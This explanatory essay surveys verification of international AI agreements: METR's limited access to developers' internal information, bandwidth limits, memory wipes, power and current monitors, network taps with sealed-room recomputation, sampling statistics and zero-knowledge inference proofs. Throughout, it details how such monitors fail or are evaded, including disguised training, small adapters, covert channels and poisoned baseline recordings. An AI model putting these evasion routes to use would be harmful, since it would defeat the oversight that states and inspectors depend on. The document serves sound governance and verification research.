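METR's Frontier Risk Report on four leading developers gives some evidence of how much an outsider can learn with a company's permission. A METR researcher who ran the process describes it on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

METR had to decide in advance what argument about risk it wanted to make, then write questions to support each part. Every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. For example, METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, and all four companies said theirs did not. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which might have revealed a problem nobody had thought to ask about.

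The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. The companies could also redact what they had shared, and for months only a few people at METR could see and discuss all of it. When those few could talk to more of their peers, new considerations came up immediately. In METR's first exercise inside a company, one employee worked for three weeks and could not tell even his manager how it was going.

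METR still learned enough to reach its conclusion about rogue deployments, and its later work inside Anthropic was more thorough. But METR was investigating loss of control, which the companies also want to avoid. An inspector from a rival state would want to know how fast the research was going and what the next model could do, and companies and their governments have much stronger reasons to hide that information.

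### What a foreign rival could rely on

A rival government has access to only a small part of this information:

| Arrangement | Who receives the confidential details | What a rival can see |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's emergency office | The company's published framework |
| EU AI Act and code | The European Commission | Some published summaries |
| White House accord | The company's board | Announcements by the companies |
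| Anthropic's wait | Anthropic | Anthropic's statements |
| METR's assessments | A few METR staff | Reports after redaction |

The public documents have some value. A company can face penalties in California for publishing false statements about its risks, so its framework is better evidence than a press release. Whistleblowers and incident reports also make it harder to hide a serious accident for long. A rival that already had intelligence about a project could check it against the public record.

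However, these rules protect the public from the companies, and a rival may worry more about the company and its government working together. In that case, the officials who receive the reports would have strong reason to keep them secret and could decide not to enforce the rules. The rules may not last, either. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei recalling a 2025 attempt to block state AI regulation with no federal law in its place. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want any future federal law to let states set stricter rules, but Congress could decide otherwise.

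The United States would have the same difficulty with China. China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI, as issued, exempt organisations that develop and use the technology without offering it to the public in China, so the rules don't cover internal research.

A state that wanted to reassure a rival could start by sharing the internal-use summaries that its companies already write. This would take little effort, but the summaries are the companies' own accounts of the risk of accidents and misuse. The rival would learn almost nothing about how much of the companies' computing went to AI research, and could not check the summaries against how the chips were used.

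## Can an inspector tell training from inference after certification?

An inspector who can't rely on a company's summaries could take measurements from the chips instead. Training and inference use the same chips and much of the same arithmetic, but the chips communicate differently during training than during inference, so they also draw power differently.

To train a large model, a developer divides each batch of text among many groups of chips. Each group uses its share to calculate a gradient, a list of how much each weight should change, which is as big as the model itself. In ordinary training, the groups exchange and average their gradients at every step so that they all start the next one with the same weights. For inference, each group can keep its own copy of the model and work alone, so little has to go in or out except the text of prompts and answers.

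### Limits on traffic between chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares the data rates of training and inference for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 chips. Each gradient is about 810 gigabytes and each training step took about 6.2 seconds, so a group had to send and receive 131 gigabytes per second. For inference, the same group would receive about 85 kilobytes of text per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

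Inspectors could use this gap by requiring fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They would need cameras, occasional visits and some protection against hidden radio links, but no access to the code, weights or data.

A developer can reduce how much data the groups must exchange during training. In experiments on models with up to about a billion parameters, groups trained for 100 or more steps between exchanges, and the models lost little quality. Other researchers compressed gradients more than 100-fold. If both methods worked together on a model like Llama, each group would need only about 13 megabytes per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would still make such training about 100 times slower. The developer could instead put different layers of the model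 in different groups. In that report's example, training would then process only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's actual training.

The limit would therefore seriously hinder another large pre-training run, but it would do much less to prevent the smaller changes a developer might make to a certified model. At the speed assumed earlier, a single group of 128 chips could fine-tune the example model on a billion tokens in a little over three hours without sending anything to another group.

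The table shows how long different kinds of data would take to cross the slow link. The times are based on 16 bits per number and the assumption that the example model has no parameters beyond its 100 billion active ones.

| Data | Size | Time at 125 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| A million tokens of text | 2.1 megabytes | 17 seconds |
| Rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model | 6 megabytes | 48 seconds |
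| A compressed weight update | 3 gigabytes | 6.7 hours |
| All the example model's weights, or one gradient | 200 gigabytes | 18.5 days |

The last row is also a problem for honest developers, who need to load new models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a switch that briefly restores the fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the example model would load in four seconds. A retrained version would load as quickly, so inspectors would have to check which version the developer loaded.

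Images and video need far more bandwidth than text. A company offering video generation or agents that work from a stream of screenshots would need a higher bandwidth limit, and the extra capacity could also carry weight updates.

### Reinforcement learning as the ambiguous case

Much of reinforcement learning is inference. In the trillion-token run on the example model, generating the rollouts takes only a quarter of the operations but more than half of the chip time, because generation runs more slowly than the updates. If generation runs at 10% of peak speed and the updates at 40%, generation takes about 560,000 chip-hours and the updates take 420,000. The developer can also shrink the updates by discarding rollouts that teach the model little, such as those for problems it always solves. If the developer trained on only a tenth of the rollouts, the updates would take about 42,000 chip-hours,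 or 7% of the new total, and about 60 chips could do them in a month.

Those 60 chips could be somewhere else. Cursor generated rollouts and updated weights in separate clusters for ordinary commercial reasons. If a state had a small data center that inspectors didn't know about, it could update the weights there and generate the rollouts at the declared site, where inspectors would find chips running a model and producing text.

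A bandwidth limit is designed to let this text out, so it can only slow the return of the updated weights. A 3-gigabyte update, similar in size to Cursor's, would take most of a working day to arrive. Rollouts would come from an out-of-date model for hours at a time, which would probably slow learning. A rank-1 adapter, which was enough in Thinking Machines' mathematics experiments, could arrive in about a minute.

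*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned that the limits it sets out might fail if inference to create training data made up most of the cost of training. Reinforcement learning has since shifted training somewhat in that direction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also predicts that training and inference will become harder to tell apart as their patterns of computation converge.

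An inspector who reads the text might not be able to tell training from inference either. Suppose one agent fixes a bug for a customer, another fixes the same bug for the research division, and a third fixes it as a practice task in reinforcement learning. All three read the code, propose a change and run the tests. The practice task differs only in that a grader scores the transcript and the developer trains on it. A developer can also decide to train on a transcript after the work is done, so text that was plainly produced by inference can later become training data.

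Inspectors could re-run a sample of the work to see whether a changed model produced it, but rollouts from the certified model would pass this check.

### Wiping the memory

Inspectors could also require the developer to erase the chips' memory at intervals and then reload only approved models. A group that was secretly training would lose its progress unless it could send the result out first. The link would also limit how much new material could come in between wipes:

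data from outside ≤ link speed × time between wipes

At 125 kilobytes per second, a group could receive 450 megabytes in an hour or about 11 gigabytes in a day. Daily wipes would allow the 3-gigabyte update, but hourly wipes would stop it. They would also stop the three-hour fine-tuning job, because the group couldn't save its 200 gigabytes of new weights elsewhere in time. But an adapter is small enough to copy out before a wipe and load again afterwards.

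The inspectors don't trust the developer's machines, so they need proof that the wipe happened. *Memory Wipes*, by Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on verification, describes early experiments with one way to get it. The inspectors send a short random key, and the machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. The inspectors then ask for numbers from random locations and allow about a millisecond for each reply. Each number depends on a long chain of others, which a machine that hadn't stored the number would have to rebuild. In the test, a processor could do about 41,000 steps in a millisecond, so Amodo Design chose chains that would take at least 65,536 steps to rebuild. A machine that answers in time must have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else. The machine also has to fill all its memory at once, because otherwise it could move hidden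 data from one part to another.

Amodo Design estimates, by scaling up its test results, that a tray of Nvidia GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. The disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 over a full write, which took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would need about 24 hours.

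Even then, some storage might remain unwiped. Amodo Design expects to reduce the unwiped memory to less than about a gigabyte, but solid-state drives also have spare space that the computer normally can't reach. By one reading of the company's early estimates, a full rack has more than 100 terabytes of this spare space, enough for 500 copies of the example model.

A simple remedy would be to keep the disks outside the racks and load approved models from a separate store, which would cut the time for a wipe to about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would then take up 3% of the rack's time, but a wipe after every hour of work would take up 42%. Inspectors could also run their own servers that fill the racks with random data over the fast internal network. Amodo Design calculates that sending 500 terabytes would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. At 4 terabytes per second it would take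 about two minutes, though ordinary disks couldn't write that fast.

Wiping memory limits what a developer can do with any output channel that inspectors' checks miss. Some people who work on verification have asked why it is needed, since it wouldn't matter what else was in memory if inspectors could confirm that every output came from an approved model. The usual answer is that no check will catch every bit of data that leaves a building.

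*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) looks instead for a difference in how the work is structured. It argues that inference workloads are naturally "compartmentalized" and that frontier training cannot be. Roughly, inference consists of many small jobs, each of which anyone could repeat with the model and a short input. A training step also needs the weights from the previous step, which are far larger than any prompt. The paper proposes ways to check for compartmentalization without revealing confidential information. An adapter would probably be the hardest case here too, because at 6 megabytes it is only about three times the size of a million-token prompt.

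### The rhythm of a data center's power

When thousands of chips train a model together, they all draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange gradients. This cycle can repeat about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls with it. Inference doesn't produce this pattern because requests start and finish at different times. A meter on the building's power supply could therefore detect training without the operator's help.

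Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method that follows the rhythm of power use as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed only two readings per second. Of the eight kinds of disguise they tried, only one hid much of the training. Over a full day, the method still detected the strongest version of that disguise in 87% of cases. In a test on a small model, that version nearly doubled the computing needed for the same result.

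No one has yet tried the method on a real data center. Some ordinary work, such as processing large batches of documents, might produce a rhythm similar to training's, and equipment that smooths the load for the power grid could remove that rhythm. The method searches only for cycles lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. Llama's training steps took around 6.2 seconds, so the method might miss a similar run unless it detected shorter cycles within each step.

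The bigger problem for a certified model is that Kimpson and colleagues looked for one dominant training run. Their simulated data center always had small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background, which together used about 10% of the computing equipment's peak power. The trillion-token run on the example model would need only about 1% of the chips in a large data center, so it would be part of that background. If an agreement permitted some fine-tuning, the method could not reliably tell a permitted run from a forbidden one.

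Inspectors might hope to use the total amount of electricity instead. The relation is simple:

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

Inspectors who know only how much energy a machine used cannot tell exactly how many operations it performed, because the operator can change the energy per operation by choosing a different number format, clock speed or type of data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, on Nvidia A100 chips, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. In the most favourable case, where the inspectors could also re-run the declared work and rely on other restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

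If the same percentage applied to 100,000 H100 chips, it would allow about 1.5 × 10^25 hidden operations in a month, more than the example model's entire pre-training used.

### Sensors on individual chips

A sensor closer to the chip can pick up much finer detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights.

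The recordings included both full fine-tuning and LoRA. When the researchers mixed small LoRA updates into a long stream of inference, a classifier not trained on such mixtures detected the updates only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98%. But the inference recordings included only prompt processing (prefill), not the token-by-token generation (decoding) that takes up most of a rollout.

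A classifier like this also needs examples of training, and a developer may train in a way that the examples don't cover. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead fitted a model only to permitted work (prefill, decoding and idle time), so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and divided it into five-second windows. For each window, the software calculated 25 features of the signal and scored how unusual they were. The threshold came from a second recording of permitted work. The monitor raised an alarm when the scores for three of five successive windows crossed the threshold.

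The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid short bursts of training, from about five seconds to four minutes long, within ordinary inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that he scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, but an alarm was already on when 47 of them began.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. There were no false alarms during the half hour of decoding, but that is too short a test to rule out several an hour. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, putting a monitor on each of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to combine the signals from many chips or wait for longer patterns, and Kimpson tested neither on a cluster.

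The monitor also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which inspectors would notice immediately. But when the recording included some training, the monitor could learn to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm, so an inspector watching it could not tell the operator from an honest one.

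Inspectors could guard against this by supervising the recordings and by running known training jobs to check that the alarm works. One blinded monitor flagged only 0.17% of such a job, so this test would have exposed the fault. Another monitor still detected ordinary training but missed a disguised run, so the test jobs need to resemble the training a developer might try to hide. The recordings also have to cover several days, because a monitor whose reference came from a single session flagged 29% of decoding from other days as unfamiliar.

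Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, about 600 times fewer than the example model, and ran on one chip. He recorded both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and some of the hidden bursts of training lasted only seconds. The experiment did not include LoRA updates thinly mixed into inference, the disguise that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble, or rollouts for reinforcement learning. Rollouts consist of prefill and decoding, so a monitor that accepts both would presumably accept rollouts too. It might catch the weight updates, but only if they happened on a chip with a sensor.

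### Which changes leave a physical trace?

The table shows how well these signals would reveal each change, assuming that inspectors have limited the traffic between groups and that the chips are supposed to run only inference.

| Change after certification | Traffic between groups | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A new large pre-training run | Strong signal | Strong signal if the chips work in step |
| Fine-tuning inside one group | None | Likely signal with a sensor on each chip |
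| Generating rollouts, with updates elsewhere | Weak signal from returning weights | Probably none |
| A new scaffold or larger inference budget | None | None specific to the change |
| A switch from customers to AI research | None | Only from experiments that involve training |

A new scaffold could change the balance between prefill and decoding, but so could a new group of customers or a popular new product. If a large enough change set off a monitor like Kimpson's, the alarm would mean only that the work looked unfamiliar. The developer could truthfully explain that it had updated its software, and inspectors would add the new pattern to the permitted recording.

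AI research is slightly easier for inspectors to detect than other uses of a model, because research agents launch experiments, many of which are small training runs. On chips that are supposed to run only inference, sensors might detect these experiments even if they couldn't distinguish the agents from a service for customers. But the developer could run the experiments in another building where training is allowed. If the agents only wrote code, analysed results and produced training data, their power use and network traffic would look like those of any busy commercial service. To learn which model and scaffold had run, inspectors would need records of the work itself, such as those from the network taps in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*.

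## Can an inspector check that only the certified model is running?

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains how taps could let one state check which models another state's chips have run, without reading what the models wrote. He assumes that the government being checked (the prover) works with all of its country's companies and will cheat if it can do so secretly. He also assumes that the government doing the checking (the verifier) is equally capable and would like to steal the models' weights.

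Each group of perhaps a few hundred chips gets its own tap. Everything that enters or leaves the group, including prompts, answers, files and control messages, has to go through the tapped cable.

### One request, from the tap to the verdict

Suppose someone asks the example model to fix a bug.

1. The request enters a group of chips through the monitored cable. The model writes its answer, which leaves through the same cable.
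2. The tap divides the traffic into blocks and calculates a hash of each one. It does not interpret the blocks, so it handles a prompt and a software update in the same way.
3. The hashes go to both states, which note when each one arrives. The developer keeps the traffic itself and a list of what each block contained.
4. Perhaps months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks the developer to open them.
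5. The developer copies the matching traffic into a sealed room in the same data center, along with the settings for repeating the work. Computers in the room check that the traffic gives the same hashes.
6. The computers run the declared model on the same prompt and compare the result with the original answer.
7. If everything matches, the only message that leaves the room is that the chosen hashes raised no problem.

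The hashes fix the record when the work happens, so the developer can't rewrite a request after learning that the verifier has picked it. A developer that can't produce traffic to match a hash fails the check. A mismatch in the recomputed answer is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. The checks would deter nobody if cheats could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating mismatches, but doesn't specify what it should be.

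A hash also hides the traffic only if nobody can guess what the traffic was. A typical model chooses from about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, the verifier could calculate all 200,000 hashes and find the one that matched. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that one chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin could guess any ordinary passage of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or calculating each hash over many packets of data.

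### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* advises against trying to build a chip that both states would trust, though such a chip would make all this simpler. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without altering the layout, and even an electron microscope is very unlikely to reveal the change. Arms control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

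In Cankaya's solution, each side needs to trust only its own machine. The sealed room holds at least three computers from different suppliers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. All three receive the same data and run the same checks, and no result leaves the room until their results match. A prover that wanted to pass off forbidden work as permitted would have to corrupt the verifier's computer. To smuggle out a secret, the verifier would likewise have to corrupt the prover's computer, which would otherwise not produce the same message.

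The cables need protection too. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, copies the light in one fibre into another. The developer and the verifier can both check it under a microscope. A splitter on the cable from the tap to the verifier lets the developer recalculate every hash and confirm that nothing else went out. The verifier's tap could still leak information through tiny changes in timing or in the light itself, so the developer's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on as a fresh signal. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the developer did not alter the hashes.

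Repeating the calculation takes powerful AI chips, and the verifier may have to use some it doesn't trust. The verifier's own simple computer would give those chips the prompt but withhold the original answer, so a compromised chip could match that answer only by doing the calculation correctly.

The sealed room has a precedent in arms control. Researchers built a system called CIVET that analyses the radiation from a nuclear warhead, using software both sides developed, and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. The task is harder for AI because the room's computers handle whole models and customers' messages. Even a deliberate malfunction could leak one bit, since the verifier would see that no result came out, so the parties would have to agree on how many malfunctions to tolerate.

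### Repeating a calculation exactly

AI chips don't always give the same answer twice, because they round each sum to a limited number of digits, which makes the order of addition matter. On a machine that keeps four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. If the machine adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A model adds up thousands of numbers, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software, how the chips share the model and how many requests they process together. The differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which token the model picks, which can change the rest of the answer.

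Inspectors could tolerate small mismatches, but a developer could then hide data in the output by choosing between tokens that would both pass. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips each generating 2,000 tokens per second could send out 40 megabits per second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in under three days. The example model's 200 gigabytes would take about 11 hours, and the 6-megabyte adapter from the previous section would take about a second. This is a worst case, in which every chip runs at full speed and the developer controls all the output.

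A better approach is to remove the differences. The developer records the exact weights, the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips share the model, and the random numbers that the software used to choose tokens. It also records how many requests the chips processed together, which changes from moment to moment but is a single number. The verifier can then repeat the additions in the original order, on the same type of chip or with software that imitates it. Cankaya has done this for a model with 4 billion parameters, with software he had not yet optimised for speed. DeepSeek has released software that makes V4's results repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed, so the method may also suit large commercial models.

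Exact recomputation would also protect honest developers from false alarms. If one honest request in 10,000 failed to reproduce, an inspector who made 3,000 checks a day would find a mismatch about one day in four.

### How many requests to check

Recomputing all the work could take as many chips as doing it in the first place, so inspectors would check a random sample. If a share p of the requests breaks the rules, one random check misses the violation with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent checks all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one forbidden request is:

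1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, the chance of catching a 1% violation at least once is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. For a 0.1% violation, the chance is only 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 checks. In general, a 95% chance of catching a violation rate of p requires roughly 3/p checks.

| Random checks | Chance of catching a 1% violation | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation | Largest violation that could remain after a clean result (95% confidence) |
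|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of requests, so 3,000 checks give the same confidence for a billion requests as for a million. If inspectors make 300 checks a day, they have a good chance on any one day of missing a violation that affects 0.1% of requests. They are more likely to catch it if it continues for ten days, because they will have made 3,000 checks. The formula assumes that a check always detects a forbidden request. If checks detected only half of these requests, inspectors would need twice as many checks.

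*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies the rule to 200,000 chips that serve 17 billion requests a day. After about 11,000 checks with no violations, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. If all requests take the same chip time, 0.028% of them would use the equivalent of 56 chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, 56 chips could run the example model on about 800 hour-long programming tasks a day.

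The remaining gap could also be much larger, because requests differ in length. If the forbidden requests were 100 times as long as the others, 0.028% of the requests would take up about 2.7% of the chip time, or some 5,400 chips. Research agents tend to produce long requests, so inspectors should sample by tokens or chip time, which makes longer requests more likely to be selected.

Whether 95% is enough depends on the stakes. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography: cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure is greater than the expected gain. A company that wanted a slightly better product would probably not take the risk. A government that expected lasting dominance might accept a high chance of exposure, especially if it thought it could finish before its rivals reacted.

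### Work that never enters the record

Inspectors can sample only from the record. If a developer uses 5% of its chips for work that never produces a hash, no number of checks on the recorded hashes will reveal that work.

A tap records the traffic on a cable but not the calculations that computers perform. If a hidden model sends an answer through the cable, an inspector who recomputes the answer with the certified model will find that it doesn't match. But an automated research project may have little reason to send anything out. Its agents, experiments and training runs could all be in one data center, exchanging code and results over the internal network for months.

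It therefore matters where the taps are. Cankaya and colleagues put theirs where the data center connects to the outside world, and assume that the chips mainly serve customers. They acknowledge that this placement makes it harder to export the results of hidden work but doesn't directly prevent the work. They also set no limit on hidden messages coming in. Taps around small groups of chips would catch internal research better, because agents in one group couldn't send code to an experiment in another without leaving a record, but they would still miss a project that fitted inside a single group.

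Inspectors would have to cover this gap in other ways. They could wipe the chips' memory at intervals, or compare the number of tokens in the record with the number the chips should have been able to produce. If the record accounted for only 90% of a group's capacity, the developer would have to explain the rest. This accounting also has errors, which the power readings in the previous section could only partly reduce.

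The inspectors also need to know that data can leave only through the monitored cable. A developer could try to send data by radio or through the power lines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats blocking such channels completely as unrealistic and aims to keep them below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, the example model's weights would take about 50 years to send, but the 6-megabyte adapter would take only 13 hours. Checking a declared data center also wouldn't help if the state had another one that the inspectors didn't know about.

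### How much of the tap exists

Besides calculating hashes, the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose has to block hidden messages. Each packet of data has a header, and a developer could hide a message in the header fields that the sender can fill in freely. The device would overwrite these fields with random numbers. If either state chose the numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so each state would commit to a number before both reveal theirs, and the device would combine the two. The device would also hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule, to prevent hidden signals in their timing.

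Nobody has built the device yet. The researchers wrote a simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/2,600 of the capacity of a single 100-gigabit cable. They argue that the full device is feasible because others have already built its parts. Network switches have cleaned packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and Germany's main stock exchange uses taps to record its traffic. They expect developing a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

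Storage looks affordable. For 100,000 chips generating 200 million tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the developer would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. They deliberately assumed a wasteful format that uses about 200 bytes to send each token, so a more efficient system would need much less storage.

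The design builds on two reports from 2025. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes "digital perimeters", which record commitments to all the traffic that enters and leaves a cluster of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification, including security features inside the chips and separate taps on the network. Using both would make cheating harder, because a state that found a secret flaw in the chips would still have to get past the taps. But the chip features are only as trustworthy as the chips' manufacturer, which one of the rivals may control. The taps are therefore a more promising basis for an agreement between rivals, although they are at an earlier stage of development.

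### Proofs that could replace the sealed room

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For inference, the statement is that a committed set of weights produced a particular answer. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. After each request, it encodes the whole calculation so that a single false step would cause errors almost everywhere in the encoding. It then commits to the encoding, and a hash of that commitment determines which few places the developer must reveal. The verifier checks that these places are consistent. The developer can't steer the choice away from any errors, because changing the encoding also changes the hash. Random numbers mixed into the encoding keep the revealed places from exposing the weights.

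With such proofs, the verifier's equipment would not have to handle the weights, so the sealed room would be unnecessary. The obstacle has been the computing time needed to generate the proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* bases its estimates on the zkLLM system, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model. The pass itself takes about 5 × 10^13 operations, which the chip could do in less than a second.

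In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Razzaq (2026) writes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that regulators could use them to check that companies serve only approved models.

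Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. One H100 chip can then prove about 110 tokens per second, over 40 times zkLLM's rate on an older chip. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

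Proving an answer still reportedly takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing it with standard software, or about 94 times when that software runs at its heaviest tested load. Proving every answer would be impractical for a company, but proving a random one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the chip time. At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 could produce 3,000 proofs in under eight hours. If 0.1% of answers were violations, that many randomly chosen proofs would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

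But these would have to be short requests to a model like Maverick. FlashProve can currently handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, so it could check a short customer chat but not the work of an automated AI researcher, since an agent's scaffold may give it more than 100,000 tokens to read at a time. The example model also has about six times as many active parameters as Maverick, so each token would take longer to prove.

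Rounding is a problem for proofs too. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, and nobody has yet found a practical way to reproduce a chip's exact rounding inside a proof. Anthropic ran its tests on a version of Maverick that stores each weight in only 4 bits. If a developer served customers from a more precise version, some answers it computed honestly could differ from the ones it could prove.

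The software also needs more checking. The team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to show that the protocol is sound. But the protocol exists as a paper, a Lean version and running code, and Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that all three match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The phrase "intermediate progress" fairly describes this work. It comes from the summary that accompanies Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

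FlashProve is also designed for customers, who already have the prompt and the answer, whereas a foreign inspector must not see either. A proof for an arms agreement would also have to show that the hidden text matches the tap's hash. The inspector would still need the tap, because a valid proof about one request can't show whether other work went unrecorded.

Methods that need less computation give less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the developer commit to the intermediate steps of a calculation, then reveal a random selection of them. Any one check might miss a false step, but inspectors would be sampling requests anyway, so many partial checks could be more useful to them than a few complete ones.

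### What a pass proves

If inspectors check 3,000 requests and every one passes, they know that, for those requests, the certified weights produced the recorded tokens from the recorded prompts. They can be confident that at most about 0.1% of all the recorded work came from something else.

Passing the recomputation check is therefore much more informative than a matching hash of a weights file, which can't reveal an adapter. If the developer secretly used an adapter or a fine-tuned copy, recomputing with the certified weights would usually give different text. A lightly modified model might still produce the same short answer, so *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests that the developer could also record hashes of some of the model's intermediate results, which would differ even if the text were the same.

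Companies rarely sell a base model unmodified, so inspectors would need a list of permitted versions. The developer would have to add each newly trained version to the list before using it, even internally. Keeping the list would take little work, but testing every version for dangerous abilities would take much more, and Cursor has released new versions of Composer several times a day. The parties would have to decide which changes were small enough for a version to be listed without a new inspection.

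The check would not catch changes that leave the weights alone. A developer could connect the certified model to a better scaffold or let it reason for 100 times as long, and every token would still reproduce correctly. Inspectors could find evidence of both changes in the record by counting the tokens and reading the prompts, which would include some of the scaffold's instructions. But they would have to look for it, and the agreement would need a rule against such changes. Cankaya's list of possible rules includes a requirement that developers register scaffolds as well as models.

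The check also misses use for a forbidden purpose. If one agent repairs a shop's website and another improves the training code for the developer's next model, both agents' answers pass. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect. To catch it, the computers in the sealed room would have to determine what the text was for, and he suggests that AI inspectors could read it.

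## Can an inspector learn what the inference is used for?

Suppose an agent running the example model fixes a bug in a program that trains neural networks. The request may come from a customer, such as a start-up teaching a small model to read invoices, or from a researcher at the company that developed the model. The answer can be the same, token for token, and would pass recomputation in both cases, even though who asked for the code and where it went next are different.

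Arms inspectors have the same problem with biology. War on the Rocks notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, whereas missile silos are large, stay in one place and are comparatively easy to recognise. A data center is as easy to see as a silo but, like a fermenter, can be used for very different purposes. To learn what it is being used for, an inspector has to examine records of who ran each job, have a person or a program read the text, or talk to the staff.

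### Counting who gets the output

Compute accounting assigns all of an organisation's chip-hours to categories of work and audits the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says outsiders could verify the amount and allocation of computing today or in the near future. The amount is easier to verify because inspectors can count chips, while verifying the allocation requires knowing what each job was for.

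*How to pace the US frontier*, an early proposal from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, suggests that the US government require AI companies to spend at least 70% of their computing on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. This was meant to avoid most of the need to find out what the inference is used for, since an auditor checking the 70% would mainly have to confirm who received the output.

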